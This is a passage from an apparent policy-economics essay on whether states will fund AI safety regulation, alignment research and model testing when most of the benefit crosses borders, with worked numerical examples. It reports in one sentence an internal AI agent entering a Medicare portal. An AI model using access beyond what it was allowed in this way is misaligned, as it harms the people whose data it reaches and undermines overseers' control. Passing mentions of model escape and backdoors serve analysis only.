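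Development rules will probably spread to other countries more easily than product rules, because separate versions for each market would be more expensive to maintain. A company can label AI-generated images in France and leave the label off in Brazil at little cost. But it would make little sense to train a second frontier model just to save on precautions outside Europe. The company could instead keep its model out of Europe or release it there later, and Europeans would then have to go without it or wait.

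Market size matters most when a company must pay the whole cost of compliance to satisfy the first country that requires it. Suppose a development rule costs a company 30 no matter how many countries adopt it, and the company expects profits of 200 from the EU and 20 from Australia. The company would comply if the EU adopted the rule, but would leave Australia if only Australia did. Once it complied for the EU, an identical Australian rule would add almost no cost, but a differently worded one might. Smaller countries therefore have a reason to copy the EU's rules and to leave the expensive inspections to it. Without an EU rule, two countries worth 20 each could still get the company to comply by acting together.

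Evidence for these predictions is still limited. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk products to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The predictions therefore can't be tested yet on the products about which Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025. EU rules could have caused this, but companies also had their own reasons, and most risk management was still voluntary.

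It is also hard to tell when one government has copied another. Scholefield and colleagues note that the AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing "systemic risk", while President Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. The thresholds look related, but Biden issued his order in 2023, before the EU adopted the final Act, and both could have drawn on the same research.

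Australia is trying to use market access to regulate development directly. In July 2026, two months before OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, Albanese signalled in a speech that access to the Australian market would come with conditions, according to Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points*. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that on 10 November he announced a plan for binding rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that frontier companies that want to operate in Australia would have to maintain security at all stages of development, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. Because these duties would cover development as well as sales, they could apply to an internal agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

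The plan is not yet law. The government has published no draft bill, start date or definition of a frontier company, and Information Age expects legislation in 2027. OpenAI has said it would support mandatory incident reporting in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). But reporting is among the less demanding duties, so OpenAI's support doesn't show that it would accept Australian limits on how it trains models. The parliamentary inquiry described by Xinhua also wanted Australian security agencies to get early access to new models, as a condition of letting companies train them there. That would give Australia a second source of bargaining power. It would also provide an excludable benefit, since Australian agencies could prepare before others knew what the models could do.

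According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the inquiry's final report recommends giving evaluators "employee-like access" and suggests that laboratories that train models abroad could meet the requirements through the network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then benefit from inspections that other governments largely pay for, but it would also depend on the access those institutes have. The British institute still relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

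### Laws in force, laws on the way and a voluntary accord

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test models, order companies to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce serious risks and protect the models from theft, which can benefit every country. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the rules reduce EU companies' profits only a little. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

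New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It will require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Anyone in the world can read the plans, but the reports go to New York first. The state has about 20 million residents, or 0.25% of the world's population, so its share of any global benefit is probably small. Developers and their customers, most of them outside New York, bear most of the cost. If the state bore all of it, it would have little reason to pass such a law. The same reasoning applies to Illinois, which has a smaller population and where SB 315 also concerns frontier AI.

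In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as self-regulation. If the companies keep to it, better control of their models will protect people in every country. Because it covers several American rivals, none of them has to slow down while the others carry on. But no court can enforce it, so a company that feared losing the race could abandon it. Developers in other countries have not signed, and the accord gives them little reason to relax.

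| Measure | Legal force in late 2026 | Who bears most of the cost | Where the benefit falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Binding and enforceable | Mostly foreign developers | All countries, with gaps for internal models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Developers, mostly based elsewhere | All countries for published plans, New York first for incident reports |
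| White House accord | Voluntary | The companies that signed it | All countries, if the companies comply |
| Australia's plan | Not yet law | Foreign developers | Australia first for incident reports, all countries for security during development |

Each binding measure in the table comes from a government whose residents bear only a small part of the cost. The US federal government, whose residents would bear much more of it, chose a voluntary accord. This pattern fits the incentives of host and user states, but the US choice could also reflect Trump's general dislike of regulation. EU lawmakers also had many aims for the AI Act besides preventing catastrophes, so the pattern is weak evidence that governments act on these incentives.

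Britain could be a better test, because it hosts important AI research but has fewer frontier developers than the United States. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a regulator that could pause high-risk training, and safeguards that apply during development as well as after release. It also believes that British expertise in testing could support a large export industry. Foreign companies' payments for British testing would be a home benefit from rules whose protection is mostly global. The committee did not estimate the size of that industry. Its best-known figure, that AI could make the British economy up to £400bn larger after ten years, is for AI as a whole, not the safeguards.

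## Can a country keep the benefits of alignment research to itself?

Rules on AI development can only require precautions that exist, and researchers are still looking for reliable ones for the most capable models. Governments pay for part of that search by funding alignment research. A country can keep the results secret, but it can't keep all of the benefit for its own residents, because a lower risk of worldwide catastrophe protects people everywhere.

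### From a grant to fewer harms

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University have a grant from the Alignment Project, an international fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute. They are working on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* explains that today's optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which solution a training run will reach. The Stanford optimiser is meant to follow a known probability distribution, which could help developers steer training away from misaligned solutions.

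If alignment research produces a method that works, the researchers and their funders can keep it from other countries while only they know about it, although staff may talk or change jobs. They lose that control once they publish it. The knowledge is also non-rival, meaning that a laboratory in Seoul can use the method without leaving less of it for one in London.

Some developers may be unable to use an alignment method even after it is published. A developer needs staff who can adapt the method to its own model and computing power for the training run, and a government can withhold chips by restricting exports. The developer also needs access to the training process, which a university or ministry that rents a finished model doesn't have. But a country with no frontier developers needs none of these things to benefit. It only needs the developers whose models could harm its people to use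 the method.

A developer that uses an alignment method to make its models safer can still refuse foreign customers, so patients abroad may not get a more reliable medical assistant. But if the method also stops a model from escaping and doing damage worldwide, it protects the people the developer refused to serve.

| Step | Can the state exclude other countries? |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Yes, while those involved keep the result secret |
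| Publication | No |
| Adoption by developers | Partly, by withholding chips, staff or access to models |
| Safer models | Yes, by refusing foreign customers |
| Fewer harms | Yes for harms to a product's users, no for worldwide catastrophes |

### What secrecy gains and what it costs

An invented example shows what a state gives up by keeping a method secret. One developer at home and one abroad each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe, in which the home state's residents would lose 1,000. The method cuts that chance to 0.2 per cent for any developer that uses it.

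| Who uses the method | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss to home residents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.0% | 20 |
| Only the home developer | 1.2% | 12 |
| Both developers | 0.4% | 4 |

If the state keeps the method secret, the chance of catastrophe still falls from 2.0 to 1.2 per cent for everyone, and the state can't withhold that benefit even from a rival. Its residents still face risk from the foreign developer, which accounts for 10 of their remaining expected loss of 12. If the state published the method and the foreign developer used it, residents would gain another 8.

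Secrecy makes sense for the state only if it gains more from secrecy than from sharing the research. Keeping the research secret might help a home developer win customers with more reliable models, or let the country's army trust models with tasks that a rival's army can't yet automate. Some safety methods also make models more capable. The Stanford team will test whether a change to a model's design can speed up training and improve performance, which would also be useful to a rival.

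Suppose secrecy is worth 5 to residents, and publishing is worth 8 to them if the foreign developer uses the method. The state should publish if it is sure the developer will use it. If the chance is only 50 per cent, the expected gain from publishing is 4, and secrecy is better. A government that takes the risk of catastrophe seriously may therefore still keep the method secret because it doubts that its rival would use it.

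A third choice is to trade the method to the foreign developer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader in a technology race shares technical discoveries and the other side agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The two sides can sometimes sustain this bargain without an outside court to enforce it. When the prize for winning is large, whether the bargain can prevent a race depends on the size of the leader's lead. One drawback of openness is that a state that has already published everything has nothing left to trade in this way. The state must also be able to tell whether the other side is keeping its promise.

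The case for publishing is weaker when the harms would stay within one country. If the foreign developer's failures would hurt only patients in its own country, publication would not protect the home state's residents, and even a small commercial advantage is enough to justify secrecy. How much a government publishes may therefore depend on whether it believes the dangers would cross borders.

### What rivals could share safely

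In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet detonation could have started a war that killed Americans, so sharing the designs helped protect the United States too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues) describes this case and adds that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons.

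Few AI safety methods are as easy to separate from the technology they protect. Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of technical work for four risks. Joint work can make AI more capable or help a rival catch up. It can also expose secrets outside AI. For example, researchers who want to estimate how much damage an AI-enabled attack could do to a country's power grid need to know the grid's weaknesses. Finally, a partner can abuse its access, perhaps by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides will use.

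| Area | Example | A risk of sharing it with a rival | How hard is cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Easier |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | States push for standards that favour their own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster | A rival uses it to develop harmful systems | Harder |
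| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks | The test reveals secrets or ways to get more out of a model | Harder |

Verification is well suited to cooperation between rivals because it mostly confirms claims that one side has already made. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let foreign aircraft photograph a country's territory using only certified sensors of a set resolution. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. In harder areas, much depends on exactly what rivals test and share. They could jointly test whether models make false statements without touching on military secrets, and sharing software for running tests reveals less than sharing the tests themselves.

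Bucknall and colleagues based these judgements on argument and historical comparison, and did not try to weigh the risks against the benefits. Their list also leaves out the core of alignment research, which is methods for training a model to behave as intended. They mention one such method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as an example of safety work that also improves performance. In this method, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. The areas that look safest for rivals to share mostly help states check and coordinate precautions, so a state might share its work in all of them while keeping its best alignment methods to itself.

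Academics already share a good deal of their work. Since 2017, when it overtook Britain, China has been the country whose researchers most often write AI safety papers with Americans, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author. A government that wanted to keep alignment research at home would have to restrict people who are used to publishing.

### One discovery, many users

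A single discovery could in principle serve every developer, so the search for an alignment method resembles a single best effort. But because nobody knows in advance which approach will work, extra projects remain useful, unlike a second and weaker effort to deflect an asteroid. Each extra project adds less than the one before. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a good method, a second project raises the chance of success from 10 to 19 per cent. After ten projects the chance is 65 per cent, and an eleventh adds about 3.5 percentage points. Each state still has a strong reason to free-ride on the others' projects, as it does whenever the benefit depends on the total that all states spend.

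Much depends on how different the projects are. If all eleven share a mistaken assumption, the last ten add almost nothing. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research, argued that the hardest problems need independent teams that test different assumptions (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026). A small country could therefore do more for the world by funding an unusual approach than by adding to a popular one.

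Whether adoption is a weakest-link problem depends on how dangerous one careless developer is. Suppose there are five developers and, as before, the method cuts each one's chance of causing a catastrophe to 0.2 per cent.

| Developers using the method | If each of the others has a 1% chance | If each of the others has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | Almost 100% |
| Four | 1.8% | 90% |
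| All five | 1.0% | 1.0% |

With the smaller danger, every developer that adopts the method reduces the total risk by about the same amount. A government can protect its residents by requiring its own laboratories to use the method, whatever happens abroad. With the larger danger, precautions by four of the five developers achieve very little if the fifth takes none, so no country can rely on others' precautions to make up for those its own developers lack. But a country that hosts the last careless developer could demand a high price for making it comply, and a state that has paid for the research may have to pay for adoption as well.

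The right-hand column matches the view that one misaligned superintelligence would be enough for disaster, while people who expect many accidents of varying size are closer to the left-hand column. The two groups disagree about how AI systems will behave, which public-goods theory can't settle.

The number of developers that need the method also keeps growing. The British AI Security Institute compared models on hacking tasks and found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a dangerous ability first appears in three laboratories, perhaps only those three need a fix initially, but within a year many others could need it too. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it and may remove the precautions its developer added.

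### When safer technology leads to bolder use

A method that makes a technology safer can also lead people to use it sooner. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe examined this possibility in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a theoretical model of two states racing to deploy a powerful technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the model as combining two older ideas, the security dilemma of nuclear arms races and the uncertainty of patent races.

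Each state in the model has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can wait, or deploy the most powerful version of the technology that it knows how to build. A state at level 2 can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but increases the risk of a disaster for both sides. A state that reaches level 3 can deploy without danger. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses, and −1 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the two states. Because e is less than 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

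Stafford and colleagues give an example with an enmity of 0.3, in which one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. They vary the chance that deploying the most powerful version available causes a disaster. If that chance is below about 17 per cent, both states deploy it immediately. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind waits and the leader deploys only the weaker version, though both will deploy the powerful one if they draw level. Above about 20 per cent, both wait at first, and even if they draw level they deploy only the weaker version. The right-hand column below applies the model's rules to the same example.

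| Danger of deploying the most powerful version | What the states do while one is ahead | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait | 4% |
| 19% | The leader deploys the weaker version | 10% |
| 15% | Both deploy the most powerful version they have | 16% |
| 10% | The same | 11% |
| 6% | The same | 6% |

Safety research that cut the danger from 25 to 15 per cent would quadruple the chance of disaster, because two states that had been waiting would both go ahead. Even a cut to 6 per cent would leave that chance higher than before the research. But if the states were already deploying the most powerful version, every further improvement would lower the chance of disaster, as the last three rows show.

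The reversal therefore happens only when danger is holding states back. Higher enmity makes states less willing to wait, so safety improvements are more likely to reduce the total risk when rivals are very hostile. But higher enmity never lowers the risk of disaster in the model, and often raises it. Stafford and colleagues proved that the reversal occurs between evenly matched states, provided the weaker version is fairly safe and succeeds at a moderate rate. For unequal races, they relied on calculations over a wide range of values. The main results also held when there were more than two states, when disasters harmed only the state that caused them, and when no level of knowledge was completely safe.

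The model isn't based on data, so its results aren't evidence of how governments behave. Its results cover only the safest outcome consistent with each state's incentives, so real states might do worse. States in the model also choose between a few fixed versions of a technology, while a real developer can add precautions gradually.

Even so, the result suggests where a partial alignment method might backfire. Companies already sell their most capable chatbots to millions of people, so making those chatbots more reliable would probably reduce the total risk. Fully autonomous weapons are a more worrying case. Stafford and colleagues note that major military powers have refrained from fielding them, partly for fear of mistakes that kill civilians or escalate a crisis. A method that removed a third of the mistakes might persuade a military to field the weapons. Stafford and colleagues suggest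 that researchers should sometimes hold back such results until the remaining danger is much smaller, or work on the safety of a less powerful version that states might use instead.

That argument supports secrecy for the sake of the whole world, but the same model also supports an argument against it. If enmity is high and a rival is slightly behind with a technology that might work, the rival may gamble on deploying it early. Catching up would make the rival more cautious, because it could then achieve the same performance more safely, so withholding knowledge could keep it where it is most tempted to gamble. If enmity is lower, or the rival is too far behind to have much chance, it tends to wait, and helping it catch up increases the risk.

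### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, the fund that supports the Stanford team, may be the largest test so far of whether governments will share the cost of alignment research. Britain launched it in July 2025 with over £15m, and by February 2026 it had over £27m, including £5.6m (about a fifth) from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, argued at the launch that alignment research was not keeping pace with AI development. The field was also small. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had paid for about $12m of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

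Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101, and the first round supported 60 projects, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says are in eight countries. The institute gave three as examples. One is the Stanford project. In another, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help people control AI systems. In the third, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. All three are led from North America, so a fund meant to benefit only British researchers would look very different.

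The funders listed in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. No American or Chinese government agency is listed, although most of the leading AI developers are in those two countries. Either government may fund similar work elsewhere, so its absence from the list doesn't prove that it is free-riding.

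Canada and Australia are harder to explain, because in the simple theory smaller states leave a larger one to pay for a purely global benefit. One explanation is that they also benefit at home. Canada's contribution of up to $1m was specifically for Canadian research, according to CIFAR, the Canadian research institute that handled it. The money pays salaries in Canada and trains people who may later advise its government. These are home benefits even if every result is public. Joining may also have cost so little that neither government compared costs and benefits closely.

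British ministers gave domestic reasons too. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to using AI and argued that alignment research tackles it. The government linked the fund to faster medical scans, new jobs and Britain's position as a leader in AI research. Some of these benefits would reach any country that uses more reliable models. Influence over the field and contact with its best researchers would more clearly benefit Britain in particular.

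The fund's rules encourage applicants to spread their results but don't quite require them to publish. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* opened the first round to universities, non-profits and companies from any country, subject to background checks. Applicants had to outline how they would disseminate their findings, share them with the people who need them or apply them in practice, so a company could meet the condition by using its own method. Private funders also offered to invest in commercial alignment products, which a start-up might patent or keep secret. Each funder could score applications by its own criteria, so a government could favour projects it expected to benefit its own country.

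It is also unclear why companies would contribute to a public fund, because a developer that pays for published research helps its competitors. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that AI companies do too little safety research because it has large upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to other firms. Pooling money eases the first problem by spreading the cost. Contributors may also value the good publicity and the chance to hire the researchers. Glaese described OpenAI's support as a complement to its own alignment work, but outsiders can't tell whether the company would otherwise have spent the same money on internal research.

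When the British government announced the first grants in February 2026, it promised to open a second round that summer. By August, applications were closed, and the AI Security Institute had said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The change fits the prediction that states find it easy to put off spending on a global benefit, but a new grant scheme or a shortage of staff would explain it equally well. Whatever the reason, a research team that has hired people for a long project can't count on the fund to continue.

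### Testing models: published or kept for the state

Government testing of AI models is partly like alignment research and partly like home protection. A test can produce knowledge that helps every developer, and it can also give the government that runs it an early warning that nobody else has. Who benefits depends on what the testers find and whom they tell.

The AI Security Institute does both kinds of work. Its comparison of open and closed models on hacking tasks is public, so a ministry in Kenya can use it for free to plan network defences. Its testing software, Inspect, is also available to others. According to Bucknall and colleagues, an international network of AI safety institutes used Inspect and a Singaporean equivalent, Moonshot, in a joint trial. The institute's Challenge Fund offers researchers worldwide up to £200,000 per project. According to the institute's *Grants*, this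 research could feed into its own model testing and policy advice. A grant to a foreign university may therefore also benefit Britain.

Other findings are more useful to a state if it keeps them to itself. Weeks before a model's release, testers might learn that it can break into software that British hospitals use. The government can warn those hospitals privately. It can also tell the developer, which may then fix the model for customers everywhere.

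Suppose the test costs 5, the private warning is worth 4 to residents, and the developer's fix is worth 60 to the world, of which residents receive 3 per cent:

national return = (4 + 0.03 × 60) / 5 = 1.16; world return = (4 + 60) / 5 = 12.8

Without the private warning, the national return would be 0.36, and a government that counted only benefits to its own residents would not run the test. The warning makes the test worthwhile for the country that runs it, while other countries also get the fix. Testing may therefore attract public money more easily than research whose results are all published. Britain's institute has an annual budget of about £66m, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. That is more than twice what the Alignment Project raised from all its funders.

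There are good reasons not to publish everything. Some tests use special techniques to get a model to perform as well as possible on a dangerous task, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own systems. A detailed test of whether a model can help to make a weapon would also let anyone trying to build such a model measure their progress. Testers can often publish the general result and keep the questions secret, which warns other countries but doesn't let them check the result.

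The interests of the state and the world conflict more sharply if a test uncovers a flaw that an intelligence service would like to use. Telling the developer protects users in every country but ends the service's advantage. If the service keeps the flaw secret, its advantage counts as a home benefit, but the country's own residents stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. The secret may also get out. Stafford and colleagues point out that criminals have stolen cyberweapons that the US government developed and used them in their own attacks.

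## Which spending would a self-interested state choose?

A government that counts only its own residents' gains should rank the programmes that might make AI safer by national return, then fund them in that order until the money runs out or the next programme returns less than it costs. It should also account for what other countries will fund anyway, because it gains nothing by paying for a global benefit that would have arrived without its money.

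Let p be the chance that others would supply the same global benefit. The rule is then to rank programmes by:

national return = (h + (1 − p) × s × g) / c

The home benefit keeps its full value, because no other government is going to defend this one's hospitals.

### Four invented programmes

Suppose a government can choose between four programmes that cost £100m each. The table lists invented benefits in millions of pounds. At first, nobody else would fund any of the programmes, so p is zero. The two national shares, 1 and 4 per cent, are close to the British and American shares of world population.

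| Programme | Home benefit | Global benefit | National return, 1% share | National return, 4% share | World return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | 300 | 50 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Laboratory security | 120 | 2,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 21.2 |
| Regulation of developers | 80 | 5,000 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 50.8 |
| Alignment research | 0 | 20,000 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 200 |

Cyber defence returns about 3.0 to both states. Almost all of its benefit stays at home, so a larger share of the other £50m makes hardly any difference. Alignment research has no home benefit, so its return depends entirely on the state's share of the £20bn global benefit. The small state gets 1 per cent, or £200m, which ranks research second, while the large state gets £800m, which ranks it first. Research overtakes cyber defence at a share of about 1.5 per cent.

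The ranking of laboratory security and regulation also reverses as a state's share grows. The small state slightly prefers security because it has the larger home benefit. Above a share of about 1.3 per cent, a state prefers regulation because its larger global benefit matters more.

Neither state's order matches the order by world return, which is research, regulation, laboratory security and then cyber defence. The small state would fund cyber defence first, although it has the lowest world return. With £200m to spend, the small state would choose cyber defence and research, for a worldwide benefit of £20.35bn, compared with £25.08bn from research and regulation.

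Now suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that other countries would fund the research anyway. Its return falls to 0.4 for the small state and 1.6 for the large one, which puts it last for both. The small state won't fund it however much money it has, since each pound returns only 40p. The large state would still gain from funding it, but would fund the other three first. The example applies the discount only to research because a foreign government can fund a method that works everywhere, but it can't inspect this country's laboratories or guard their servers.

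Even a government that cared equally about everyone would fund regulation before research, because research's world return also falls, from 200 to 40, below regulation's 50.8. It would still fund research second, ahead of laboratory security and cyber defence.

A state can also be wrong about what others will do. The large state stops gaining from paying for research when p, the probability that another state will pay, is above 0.875, and the small state when p is above 0.5. If two large states are each 90 per cent sure that the other will pay, neither does, and each misses a benefit of £800m that it could have bought for £100m.

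These returns apply only to the first £100m. If a second £100m of cyber defence brought half as much benefit, its return would be 1.5. The large state would then fund regulation, laboratory security and even the discounted research before buying more cyber defence. A self-interested state with a big enough budget would therefore fund a mixture of these.

Officials also have to believe the figures. Attacks on hospitals happen often enough for a ministry to estimate what cyber defence saves. But the benefit of alignment research is mostly the value of avoiding a catastrophe that may never happen, multiplied by a small change in its probability. An official who thinks the £20bn figure should be £2bn will calculate a return of 0.8 for the large state, and will reject the research even if nobody else would pay for it.

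### Could the United States gain enough to pay alone?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley try to replace invented figures with real ones for the United States. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the chance of such an event in the next 100 years, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI, 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war and 3 per cent for engineered pandemics. Together these give a risk of at least 17 per cent for the century, or about 1.85 per cent for the next decade if the risk is constant.

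They then consider a package of measures against all three dangers, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect ten years of the package to cost less than $400bn and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the total risk.

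The value of a statistical life allows lives to be compared with dollars. American agencies estimate it from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7m to prevent one death on average. That is the bottom of the range the US Department of Transportation used for 2021.

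| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the risk of a global catastrophe over ten years | Their judgement | 0.1 percentage points |
| Fall in each American's risk of dying in one | 0.1 × 5/9, as 5 of at most 9 billion people would die | 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved, on average | 0.055% of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7m | $1.27tn |
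| Value today, if the benefit comes after ten years | $1.27tn / 1.07¹⁰ | $646bn |

The last step discounts the benefit by 7 per cent a year, the highest rate in the US government's guidance. This leaves a benefit of $646bn for a cost of $400bn, a ratio of about 1.6. That ratio counts only benefits to people in the United States. The same package would save about 5 million lives worldwide on average, more than 27 times the American number. The benefit would exceed the cost even if future generations were ignored, because Americans who are already alive would receive about 80 per cent of it, or $517bn.

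A state that valued lives as highly as the United States but had fewer than about 200 million people would lose by paying for the whole package alone. The calculation leaves out some home benefits, such as the help that vaccines and wastewater monitoring would give Americans in smaller outbreaks.

AI safety and governance account for at most $10bn of the cost. On the same assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a global catastrophe by only 1 in 65,000.

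### Would a finance ministry accept a ratio of 1.6?

Without more evidence, a self-interested state probably wouldn't fund an AI safety package that returns $1.60 for each dollar spent. A ministry can't afford every project whose benefits exceed its costs, and it knows that projects often cost more or achieve less than their supporters promise. If a road or a hospital returns $3 for each dollar, the ministry would fund that first.

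Shulman and Thornley reply that they chose cautious figures to see whether the package would still pass a cost-benefit test. They consider a fall in risk of 0.5 percentage points more realistic, which would raise the benefit-cost ratio to about 8. Also using the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8m per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent would raise it to over 20.

But the fall in risk is the least certain number in the calculation. To defend 0.1 points, they ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim easier to understand but isn't evidence that it's true. If the true figure is 0.05 points, the ratio is 0.8 and the package fails.

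The calculation also assumes that nobody else would achieve the same fall in risk. If there were a 40 per cent chance that other countries would do so anyway, the cautious estimate of the benefit would drop to $388bn, just below the cost. With a fall of 0.5 points, the benefit would exceed the cost unless that chance was above about 88 per cent.

A health ministry might object to the value the analysis places on life. American researchers often cite a limit of $50,000 for a treatment that adds one year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley argue that inflation and growth since the mid-1990s would raise this limit to more than $100,000. At $100,000, the package is worth $412bn and barely passes a cost-benefit test. At $50,000, it would be worth only $206bn and would fail, although they believe many of its parts would still be justified.

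The package's pandemic measures are the easiest part to justify to a sceptical ministry. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16tn, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1 per cent a year. Reducing that risk by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32bn a year, more than the measures would cost. This risk estimate is based on past pandemics, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. A ministry that insists on this kind of evidence would therefore fund the pandemic measures and turn down the AI research, even though the research is cheap.

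### How much to spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) considers AI alone. He begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of those at risk. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade, so he suggests that similar spending might be worthwhile.

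In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, usually ten years away. Let m be the share of income that they spend on safety. At the best choice:

m / (1 − m) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, and $10m is about 180 years of consumption for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so he concludes that spending at least 1.8 per cent of GDP could be right.

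His March 2025 draft then works out the best level of spending in more detail. In the main case the risk is 1 per cent, spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best level is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. None of these figures gives any weight to future generations.

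The recommended shares look far too high on the draft's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to almost 1.6 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10m per life. The cause appears to be a units error. The formula gives a share of one year's income, but Jones treats it as a share to spend in each of the ten years.

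If the costs of all ten years count, the first dollar in Jones's main case returns only about 40 cents, and the best choice is to spend nothing. If the risk is 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the first dollar returns about $2. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, though not for the next ten years alone. His case for spending can therefore still hold, but only for people who think the risk is well above 1 per cent or that safety money works better than he assumes.

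Jones's estimate of how much spending would lower the risk is far smaller than Shulman and Thornley's. At the rate in Jones's main case, $400bn of American spending would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower risk by about 20 times as much, though they spread the money over three kinds of catastrophe. Neither figure comes from data on what safety spending has achieved.

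*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a planner acting for society as a whole would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI. This holds even at the low risk estimate that the paper associates with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts such dangers. But the paper compares a risky future with one in which a good outcome is certain, so its figure is the value of complete safety, which no available programme can deliver.

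Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that Jones doesn't say who would pay, and suggests that each government could spend in proportion to its GDP. If all of them did so and every dollar returned $2 to the world, everyone could gain. But a state with a quarter of the world's income that acted alone would get back perhaps 50 cents per dollar, because most of the benefit would go abroad.

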